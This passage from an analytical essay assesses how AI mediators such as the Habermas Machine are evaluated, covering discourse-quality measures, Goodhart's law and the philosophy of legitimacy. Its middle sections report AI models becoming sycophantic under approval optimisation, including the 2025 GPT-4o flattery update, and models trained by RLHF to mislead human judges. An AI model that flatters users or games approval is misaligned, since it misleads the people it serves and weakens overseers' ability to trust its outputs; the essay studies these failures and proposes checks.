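Emotion and storytelling matter here because critics of deliberative theory, such as Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young, have long argued that a narrow focus on rational argument favours people who have learned to speak that way and undervalues testimony, rhetoric and personal experience. Their objection applies directly to the Discourse Quality Index. Suppose a 16-year-old tells the group that she could no longer get to her apprenticeship on time after the council cut the early bus. She would get 1 for justification, because the coding rules give that score to a conclusion supported only by an illustration. Ben's tidy speculation about parents gets 2, although he knows less about his subject than she does about hers.

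The index's designers can reply that they chose their ideal openly. Steenbergen and colleagues say that theorists disagree about what deliberation is, and that a measure covering every conception would be too complex to use and would contradict itself. Several of the designers also wrote *Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy* (2010) with Niemeyer, comparing rival theories of deliberation and their blind spots. In *Deliberative Citizens, (Non)Deliberative Politicians* (2017), Beste and Bächtiger, one of the index's designers, acknowledge that high-quality deliberation sometimes conflicts with democratic principles and ask when a democracy needs it.

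The Deliberative Reason Index partly answers the critics. The apprentice could express what she learned from losing her bus by how she sorts the statements, and nobody would grade how she speaks. Niemeyer and colleagues chose the word "considerations" over "reasons" partly to make room for such experience. But she can express it only if the survey includes a statement about it, and the index is still based on the assumption that people's preferences should follow from considerations they can identify. Someone who votes out of loyalty to a community, and sees nothing wrong with that, may score badly.

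Approval ratings avoid these particular disputes by counting every yes equally, whatever led to it. This also reflects the ideal that a person's reasons shouldn't affect how much their judgement counts.

Comparisons of AI mediators would be more useful if they published the result for each code instead of one total, so that readers could decide how much each code matters. In the climate comments, for example, public figures were mostly civil, rational and constructive, while other users were ruder and more emotional but engaged more with what others had written. A total could hide these differences, and which group deliberated better depends on how much a reader values engagement with others.

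## What happens when a system is optimised for approval

A researcher who uses approval to compare two finished statements can, at worst, rank them wrongly. The Habermas Machine was also trained on approval ratings, and it uses predicted approval to decide which statement people see. Optimising for high ratings favours whatever raises them, including things the designers never meant to reward. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

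### Choosing the best of 32 drafts

In a hypothetical example, a mediator writes 32 drafts and picks the one with the highest approval. Each draft's approval is the sum of two scores, one for substance (its position and reasons) and one for wording (whatever in the prose pleases readers without helping them understand). The two scores are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

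Approval works quite well for comparing these drafts. In a random pair, the draft with higher approval also has the better substance 75% of the time.

The highest of 32 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. A judge who could see substance alone would therefore pick a draft with substance of about 2.1. Approval has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the most approved draft scores about 2.9. On average, half of that score, about 1.5, comes from substance and half from wording. More generally, if substance and wording have standard deviations s and w, the most approved draft's expected substance is 2.07 × s²/√(s² + w²).

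| How the mediator chooses | Winner's substance | Winner's wording |
|---|---|---|
| One draft at random | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 32 on substance alone | 2.1 | 0 |
| Best of 32 on approval, wording equally variable | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Best of 32 on approval, wording twice as variable | 0.9 | 3.7 |

Choosing by approval still improves the substance, so a designer with no direct measure of substance has good reason to do so. But the approval score overstates the improvement. In the last row, approval rises by 4.6 points, and four-fifths of that rise comes from wording. Writing more drafts improves the substance only slowly. When wording is twice as variable as substance, the mediator would need about 1,000 drafts to get the 1.5-point gain in substance that 32 drafts give when the two vary equally.

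Substance would stop improving if better substance tended to come with less pleasing wording. For example, a draft that commits the group to a date and a cost may be harder to word pleasingly than one that praises local democracy. If wording is twice as variable as substance and the correlation between the two is −0.5, choosing by approval leaves substance no better than in a random draft. At −0.6, the chosen draft's substance is about 0.3 below average.

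Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model on people's preferences and then train a chatbot to score well on it. Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is wrong. If a system picks the best of N drafts, the share with a given trait changes by

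N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where g is 1 for a draft with the trait and 0 for any other, and U is the draft's place in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Say half of all drafts flatter the reader, and these have an average place of 0.6, against 0.4 for the rest. The covariance is 0.05, so choosing the better of two drafts raises the share that flatter from 50% to 60%. As N grows, the power N − 1 gives nearly all the weight to the top of the ranking. A trait that lowers the average score can then still spread, provided that the few highest-scoring drafts have it.

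Shapira and colleagues proved a similar result for training, and tested the idea on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models, which predict approval. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average than the corrections. Picking the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets made answers to those questions more sycophantic and answers to the rest more truthful.

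### Flattery in chatbots

The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

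On 2 May, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which says the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company changed several things at once and calls this an early assessment, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

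The evidence on testing is clearer. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Its standard evaluations also looked good, though none of those required for a launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers, who were judging something other than whether they liked the model, said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. Approval was part of the training and also helped decide the launch, much as the Habermas Machine is both trained for approval and tested on it.

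Experiments confirm that people tend to rate flattering answers higher. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. Those it affirmed became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the three experiments, people rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher for quality. Some described an AI that merely echoed their views as "objective" or "fair".

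In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied the style of the replies, from warm and human to neutral and mechanical. Style had no significant effect on the quality ratings. The flattery that raised the ratings was in what the AI said about the person's conduct, so it is a matter of substance as much as wording. However, the experiment compared only affirmation with disapproval, and no group received a balanced reply.

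Policy discussions show a similar pattern. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and the moderation of social media with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, this version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the model without special instructions and 9% for the most sycophantic version. Participants nevertheless found it the least respectful and least satisfying of the four. Its average respect rating was 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version.

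Naveed and Fain didn't vary the model's tone and its disagreement separately, so participants may have disliked the tone more than the disagreement. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users a good deal. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) suggests that ratings can even fall. In that study, quality ratings rose as replies went from critical to neutral or affirming, then dropped once the replies became openly sycophantic.

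Raters put some limit on flattery. But a system trained on their ratings would tend to settle near the level they like best, which is affirmation mild enough not to look like flattery. Such mild affirmation is also harder for an outside reviewer to spot.

### Learning to convince

A system might also learn to make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with RLHF to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They approved of the models' work more often after the training, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the task and the reward model, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. With one reward model, people accepted 65% of the wrong answers about stories, up from 41% before training.

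This became a standard example of the danger, but the experiment had serious faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether it was true.

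For one of the three set-ups, Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model. Accuracy then rose during training from 49% to 72%, and the original effect disappeared. They didn't repeat the part with human judges, so we don't know how people would have rated the corrected model's answers. They still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute the evidence for how often ordinary training produces this result.

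Their correction matters for mediators because it shows how much depends on the information the reward model receives. The Habermas Machine's reward model receives one member's opinion and one draft at a time. That is enough to predict whether Ben will recognise his worry about pupils copying their parents in the draft, but not to tell whether the draft describes Cara's view fairly or whether a claim about turnout among 16-year-olds is true. Cara's own simulated vote gives her some protection against being misrepresented, but a false claim that all five members find plausible would not count against the draft.

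### When the raters disagree with one another

A chatbot usually has to please one person, while a mediator has to please people who want different things. In a separate test by Naveed and Fain, models read accounts of the same conflict told from each side. The ordinary model cleared both narrators of blame in 25% of 1,591 pairs, and the most sycophantic version did so in 63%. A mediator can't as easily clear both sides, because they read the same text. If it tells one side that they are plainly right, the other will rate it lower.

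Adding a third part to approval in the earlier example shows how much this helps. This part, called lean, raises a draft's score with one side and lowers it equally with the other. It also has a standard deviation of 1. A mediator that picks the best of 32 drafts for Ana alone gets expected substance of about 1.2, because it selects partly for drafts that favour her. If it averages Ana's and Ben's ratings, lean cancels out and expected substance returns to 1.5. Adding a thousand more people on each side would not raise it further, as long as they all like the same kind of prose.

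Readers on opposing sides therefore provide a check on favouritism, but not on a taste they share. Similarly, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that chatbot raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, and that checking whether they agree with one another will not remove it. The bias that Shapira and colleagues describe can also favour agreement with users on both sides of an issue, so collecting ratings from both sides may not cancel it out.

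The Community Notes formula, which the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilding project borrowed, has this weakness. It counts any appeal not explained by a text's lean as merit, and that would include the appeal of a soothing style that works on everyone. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), who include one of the Habermas Machine's designers, propose letting language models write notes and learn from the ratings of people who usually disagree. They warn that such models could learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, or all converge on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. The paper reports no experiment that tests these predictions.

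A mediator may in one respect be more prone to sycophancy than a chatbot. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings favour agreement most strongly when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because people like to see their own beliefs repeated. Each member of a Habermas Machine group likewise writes an opinion and then rates statements based on it. A designer can't hand the rating to strangers, because the members have to judge whether the statement represents them, but a second set of raters could check its factual claims.

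None of this shows that the Habermas Machine flatters or misleads its users. Its search is short, and members vote on the winning drafts, which should expose drafts that appealed only to the reward model. The designers could test for a wider problem by letting the system choose from 1, 16 or 256 drafts for similar groups. If endorsement kept rising with the number of drafts while members became no more accurate about what the statement commits them to, the extra search would be producing statements that are more appealing but no clearer.

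### Checking a statement that speaks for thousands

Members of a group of five can read everyone's opinions in a few minutes and compare the statement with them. With 1,000 people writing up to 200 words each, the opinions could run to 200,000 words, and hardly anyone would notice if the statement left out a common view. Tessler and colleagues point out that it might even be based on opinions nobody submitted. Their 2026 paper treats this as a case of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI whose work is too large or difficult for people to check unaided. As checking gets harder, the risk of rewarding a system for work that only looks good increases.

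One of the designers' suggestions is to train a second AI to criticise the statement. They cite a 2022 study by Saunders and others in which AI critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. A critic could point out, for example, that the statement omits bus fares, which 140 residents mentioned. Critics can be wrong or unfair, so the designers consider having AIs criticise the critiques or argue against each other in front of a human judge. Li and colleagues propose something similar for Community Notes, with one AI attacking a note's sources and logic while another defends the note.

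These methods direct readers' attention to substance, which an approval rating alone does not do. They work best when the critic makes claims that a person can verify, such as the number of residents who mentioned fares. If developers trained the critic on how convincing people found it, they would face the original problem again, this time with people persuaded by the critic's wording. Tessler and colleagues describe the evidence that debate works better than a single critique as promising but unsettled.

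Their other main suggestion is to break the task into pieces small enough for people to check. An early example is a 2021 project that summarised whole books using a version of GPT-3 that could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. The project summarised short passages and then combined the summaries. The virtual tables described earlier apply the same idea to deliberation. For a thousand residents, they would produce 111 statements across three levels.

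At the bottom level, residents can check their table's statement against their own opinions. At higher levels, a reader compares one statement with the ten below it. That means reading about 1,400 words instead of 200,000, based on the Habermas Machine's average of 126 words a statement.

Access to the statements is only useful if people inspect them, and few residents will read all 111. The organisers could randomly assign each merger to several residents from the tables concerned, and pay them to list what it dropped. The simulated elections also pose a problem, because the reward model learned to predict how individuals would rank statements, but at the upper levels the inputs would be statements from whole tables. If the model treated each table as one voter, a member who had reluctantly accepted the table's text would count as a supporter from then on. Asking members to rate the final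 statement directly would reveal some of that lost opposition.

Tessler and colleagues also suggest letting participants see and correct the system's predictions of how they would vote, and asking follow-up questions when a prediction is uncertain. This would make the simulated election more accurate and help most with people whose views the model tends to get wrong. It wouldn't reduce the advantage of pleasing prose, because even a perfect prediction of someone's approval would reflect their taste in writing.

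Developers need a check on the system that they keep out of its training. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when tests with users look good. Enríquez and colleagues want developers to judge deliberation systems by how informed and representative the resulting discussion is, rather than by engagement. An organiser could apply both ideas by giving a separate panel the power to send back popular statements that misreport what people wrote. If the developers then trained the system on the panel's decisions, it would start learning what the panel tends to miss, and they would need a new check.

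## Acceptance and acceptability: what agreement can justify

A panel can confirm that a popular statement is accurate by comparing it with what members wrote, but this doesn't show that anyone ought to accept it. Suppose the council wrongly tells the voting-age group that the town will lose a grant unless they all back the statement. If all five then back it, they have accepted the result only because of a falsehood. Members can also reject a result they have good reason to accept. Even if nobody misleads them, one member might reject a sensible compromise because she dislikes the councillor who suggested it.

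Political philosophers call a result acceptable if the people it affects would have good reason to accept it under fair conditions. This is stricter than the acceptability account of approval discussed so far, in which people only put up with a text. Ratings are evidence of acceptability in this stricter sense only if the conditions were fair and people had good reasons for their answers.

### Agreement for reasons

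Jürgen Habermas built his theory of democracy on the stricter idea. As Zaghouani summarises it, a norm is valid if everyone affected could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. Counting actual agreement doesn't settle whether a norm is valid, because the test is whether people could agree, including those affected who are outside the room. In such a discourse, anyone may speak and question any claim, and the only pressure is what Habermas called the "forceless force of the better argument".

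Habermas also distinguished consensus, in which the same reasons convince everyone, from compromise, in which each side accepts the result for its own reasons, often that the alternatives are worse. A compromise can still be legitimate if the bargaining was fair. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) lists a third kind of agreement, acquiescence to difference, and raises the question of whether participants recognise their agreements and disagreements as legitimate. Someone who rates a group statement "agree" could be expressing any of these three kinds of agreement.

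The philosopher David Estlund questions whether a fair procedure is enough to give authority to a decision. If it were, he argues, a community could settle its laws by flipping a coin, which gives each side an equal chance. Most people think a vote after discussion has more authority than that. Estlund's explanation is that discussion and voting tend to reach better decisions than chance does. He adds that this claim must itself be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, which stops a group of experts from taking over just because they are probably right.

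The Habermas Machine gives every member's predicted ranking equal weight, but picking one of its sixteen drafts at random would also treat members equally. If Estlund is right, participants' belief that a process was fair, which 89% held in the moral-graph study, isn't enough to give the outcome authority. That would also require evidence that the process tends to produce better decisions.

Estlund's demand assumes that some decisions are better than others whatever procedure produced them. Revel and Pénigaud, following Habermas, deny that such a standard exists and say that a fair process gives its results only a presumption of rationality. Most policy questions involve both facts and judgements. Whether 16-year-olds vote as their parents do is a factual question, while how much it would matter is a judgement. Estlund's demand applies at least to the factual part, and a mediator that never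 checks members' factual claims does nothing to meet it.

### Agreeing about the disagreement

The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer proposed a different goal in 2006. They argued that people who will never share a view can still reach a "meta-consensus" about which views deserve to be taken seriously. Flechtner describes this as a move away from the assumption that deliberation should end in complete agreement. Dryzek and Niemeyer distinguished agreement about values, beliefs and options, which might look like this for Ana, Ben and Cara:

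| Subject | What they might agree on | What they might still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Teenagers' interests and independent judgement both matter | Which matters more |
| Beliefs | It is credible, but unproven, that pupils copy their parents' votes | Whether they do |
| Options | The choices run from no change, through council elections only, to all elections | Which to choose |

If all three members agree on where the options lie along a single line, and each likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority votes can't form a cycle in which each option loses to another. The favourite of the member in the middle, here Cara's council elections, beats every other option in a head-to-head vote.

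Endorsement scores can miss whether participants see each other's reasons as legitimate. Members of a group might reject every statement they receive and still come to see their opponents' reasons as legitimate, or they might unanimously endorse a text while each thinks the others' reasons are silly. Researchers could check this by asking members whether a sensible person could hold the view they reject.

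In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues use "meta-consensus" differently, to mean accepting an outcome because the process was fair. Someone can do that while thinking the other side's values have no merit, as people often do after losing an election.

### The case against the Habermas Machine

Palomo Hernández argues that the machine's design falls short of deliberation however well its statements score. His main argument runs as follows:

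1. In a deliberative democracy, people form their political preferences by giving one another reasons in public.
2. The Habermas Machine takes people's preferences as given and looks for the text that will win the most support.
3. Its participants write and vote alone, and never answer one another.
4. Therefore the machine aggregates preferences, and what its participants do is not deliberation.

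The second premise is somewhat overstated. Members change their positions during a session, and they can respond to one another's reasons as the group statement presents them. Palomo Hernández replies that these changes come from a prediction of what people will accept, not from argument between peers, and the convergence experiments don't rule that out. He also calls the design utilitarian, based on the averaging formula from the 2022 system. That label fits the later machine less well because it uses rankings, although a ranking rule still counts preferences without examining them.

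The third premise is true, and the designers intended it. They call the format caucus mediation and argue that people may be franker when they don't have to worry about how they look to others.

Defenders can answer the complaint about counting preferences by pointing out that human assemblies also end in votes, and that no one's reasons are examined in a vote either. Palomo Hernández accepts that many of his criticisms apply to other organised forums. But the comparison with assemblies doesn't answer the complaint about missing argument, because members of a citizens' assembly can challenge one another before they vote, and for Habermas a majority decision is only a pause in a continuing argument.

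Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine needs an agreement to succeed and cannot conclude that the parties' positions are irreconcilable. This is true of the procedure, since the simulated election always produces a winner, but members can still reject the winning statement. Tessler and colleagues add that a statement can record a dispute, as in "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y".

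That reply supports the design but makes the scores harder to interpret. Suppose a statement reads "Most of us would lower the voting age, and some of us would not." Ben, who wants to keep it at 18, can truthfully say he agrees. The group could reach 100% endorsement without anyone conceding anything. Researchers would need to ask members separately whether the statement fairly records the group's views and whether they support what it recommends.

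Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, objects to consensus as a goal. As Zaghouani reports it, the argument starts from Habermas's theory. People who argue sincerely have to be open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to get their way. This openness is a condition for deliberation, not its purpose. Optimising a system for consensus treats the condition as the purpose, and may undermine people's autonomy in forming their views. Palomo Hernández reads Habermas the same way, and notes that in 2022 Habermas called consensus "unattainable".

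This seems right as a reading of Habermas, but it doesn't follow that a mediator who aims for agreement does any harm. A mediator in a pay dispute wants a deal, and the two sides can still argue as hard as they like. With the Habermas Machine, however, members learn about one another's views only through its statements. If the winning draft omits an awkward reason because including it would reduce support, the other members can't answer it. Researchers could test for this by comparing how many of the members' reasons appear in winning and losing drafts.

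*Computation and Deliberation*, an essay in Communications of the ACM by the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra, focuses on relations between people. Sætra says that deliberation is valuable partly because it builds trust, empathy and mutual respect, and that the experiments neither brought participants together nor measured how they felt about one another. He concludes that the results can't show whether the machine resolved tensions or created "the illusion of consensus", and that isolated people interacting with a machine are not deliberating at all.

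The first conclusion is sound. In their reply, Tessler and colleagues cite surveys in which participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, but people can learn what their opponents think without respecting them. The second depends partly on what "deliberation" means. It also depends on whether a good proposal, and people's long-term acceptance of it, require personal relationships, which the designers consider an open empirical question. They concede that a policy may fail in practice if the people who support it in principle don't trust one another.

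Better measurement would answer some of these objections, while others would remain even if every participant gave the highest score on every scale:

| Objection | Would a better measure answer it? | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody measured trust or respect | Yes | Questions about the other members, before and after |
| Endorsement may mean only "this is a fair record" | Yes | Separate questions about accuracy and support |
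| Members never argue with one another | No | A stage in which they can reply to each other |
| The mediator aims for agreement | Partly | A check on which reasons it drops, and an option to report that there is no common ground |
| The designers and an AI chose the questions | No | Letting participants set the agenda |

The last objection, also from Palomo Hernández, concerns how the questions were chosen. A language model generated them from the designers' examples, which ranged from corporate taxes to whether horoscopes are good for people, and the designers removed any they thought likely to provoke offensive comments. He acknowledges that this isn't strictly part of the machine, since a group could bring its own question. But people can approve of an answer and still think the question was the wrong one to ask.

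The designers' broadest defence is that the machine belongs inside a larger process. Tessler and colleagues say that its statements are proposals rather than binding policies. This lowers the standard approval has to meet, because a proposal only has to be worth discussing. It also makes the machine's legitimacy depend on what others do with the proposal. Palomo Hernández observes that the design includes no link to the wider public through intermediary groups, which could be parties, unions or local associations. If a council adopted the statement the next morning, the larger process would not have taken place.

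### Is there a collective will to find?

Revel and Pénigaud question an idea that both sides can slip into, that a group has a will which a good enough system could discover. They argue that there are only "reasonable representations" of what a people wants, and that every one depends on the procedure behind it. They give an example with seven voters and three candidates:

| Voters | First choice | Second | Third |
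|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | A |

A wins if only first choices count. It also beats each rival head-to-head by four votes to three, so the Habermas Machine's voting rule would choose it too. But if a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, B wins by nine points to eight, because three voters rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Both rules are reasonable, so neither result is the group's true preference.

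High approval can help to show that people recognise themselves in the result, which Revel and Pénigaud call the mirror criterion, but it can't prove that a system has found the collective will. Approval is much weaker evidence for their reflective criterion, that people should have thought about their own view in relation to others'.

They would use such results to suggest directions, and they strongly oppose making them binding. Their argument that the collective will is indeterminate can't justify this on its own, since election results also depend on the rules used and we still treat them as binding. Their stronger argument is that voters can see how an election counts their votes, while participants can't see how a language model weighed their words or hold it responsible for the outcome. They also warn that if anyone could claim to embody the people's will perfectly, critics would seem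 to be opposing their own wishes. An official who cited 95% approval to dismiss objections would be treating critics this way.

They also note that members of a citizens' assembly get to know one another over several weekends and take responsibility for their proposals as a group. AI-facilitated judgements don't come from such a group. Five strangers can all endorse a sentence beginning "We believe" without ever meeting to defend it.

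### Accepting a decision one dislikes

People who like a decision have an obvious reason to call the process fair. Political scientists therefore pay special attention to "losers' consent", meaning whether people who didn't get their way still accept the outcome as legitimate. This is a harder test than endorsement because losers can't be accepting the outcome just because they like it. It is also closer to what a democracy needs, since its laws have to bind people who voted against them.

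*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 181 Americans. One of the researchers, Michiel Bakker, also helped design the Habermas Machine. Participants voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and then learned that each decision had gone against them. About half had earlier spoken with an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a map of the interviewees arranged by predicted support, and could listen to them describe their experiences. The others saw only the result and a brief justification.

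These are the map's effects in standard deviations. The second column gives the effect for people who had been interviewed, calculated by combining the published coefficients.

| Outcome | Not interviewed | Interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Understood how the decisions were reached | +0.77 | +0.45 |
| Trusted the process | +0.71 | +0.18 |
| Willing to comply | +0.34 | +0.11 |
| Felt heard | +0.29 | +0.09 |

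The map had no clear effect on people's support for the policies themselves. Among those who hadn't been interviewed, trust rose without a matching change of opinion, and an endorsement score would not have distinguished trust from support for the policies.

The effect on trust was much smaller among people who had given interviews, and this was the only statistically significant difference between the two groups. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing. That matters for AI mediation, where everyone contributes. One interviewee who didn't see the map said that when a decision went her way "they must have listened", but that she wouldn't have felt heard if it had failed.

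The evidence on compliance is weak even in the first column, where the effect fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). The question closest to losers' consent was whether people would still adhere to decisions they disagreed with. Seeing the map raised answers by only 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, a difference chance could easily explain.

The experiment also shows how far people's acceptance of a decision can differ from its acceptability. The decisions were simulated, and the researchers showed each person a skewed selection of real interviewees so that everyone lost. For the minimum wage, supporters saw a crowd whose average predicted support was about 41%, while opponents saw one averaging about 63%. This was a sensible way to study losing, but it means that people came to trust votes that nobody had counted. Agreement with "I trust the legitimacy of the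 votes" rose by about 1.5 points among those who saw the map without being interviewed. One participant suspected that the percentages weren't real, but heard their own recording and decided that they were.

The researchers could get closer to measuring acceptability by explaining exactly how a decision came about, including what the system left out, and then asking people again whether they accept it. Acceptance is better evidence of good reasons if it survives this disclosure. In this experiment, participants would presumably have withdrawn their acceptance. For a Habermas Machine group, the disclosure could include the losing drafts and every member's original opinion.

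It is easy for participants to say they would comply with a policy that will never take effect. The study had no winners, so it can't show whether the map narrowed the gap between winners and losers. Its comparison group received so little information that almost any explanation might have helped. People may also comply out of resignation. One participant said they would go along with a decision "if you don't have a choice", while another objected that majority support is "not a reason" for a policy. The second participant was asking for a reason, which Habermas thinks a legitimate decision should offer.

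### People who never took part

All these measures cover only the people who took part. If 1,000 residents of a town of 50,000 discuss its voting rules and 95% approve of the result, 950 people have accepted it, or about 2% of the town. If the participants were a representative sample, we could use their answers to predict what the other residents would think after the same discussion. But predicting that people would agree is not the same as getting their agreement, and the sample may not be very representative. According to Revel and Pénigaud, only about 8 to 13% of people invited to a citizens' assembly usually agree to take part.

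Tessler and colleagues use this problem to defend digital deliberation. They argue that meeting in person may benefit those who attend, but that the disadvantage to those left out also counts, and that an AI mediator could include many more people. The work involved also limits participation. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and explores delegating this work to AI representatives. A representative's approval would carry some authority if the person it represents had chosen it and could overrule it, but otherwise that approval would be another prediction.

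Some affected people can't take part however large the forum is. Tessler and colleagues open their paper with the 20-year public consultation that reshaped how the United States allocates donated kidneys. Many of the patients who now depend on the rules were presumably healthy during it. The voting-age group has a similar gap if all five members are adults, because the change would apply to people who are now 14 or 15.

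Participants' votes can't show that people who didn't vote consent, but a group can still offer those people reasons. An organiser could take the finished statement to teenagers, or to recent kidney patients, and ask what they object to and whether the stated reasons answer their objections. The experiment by Fulay and colleagues gives some grounds for hope, since the map increased trust most among people whose own stories weren't on it. But those people had voted, and one of them still felt at a disadvantage to the people who had been interviewed, saying that being able to speak "gave meat to their vote".
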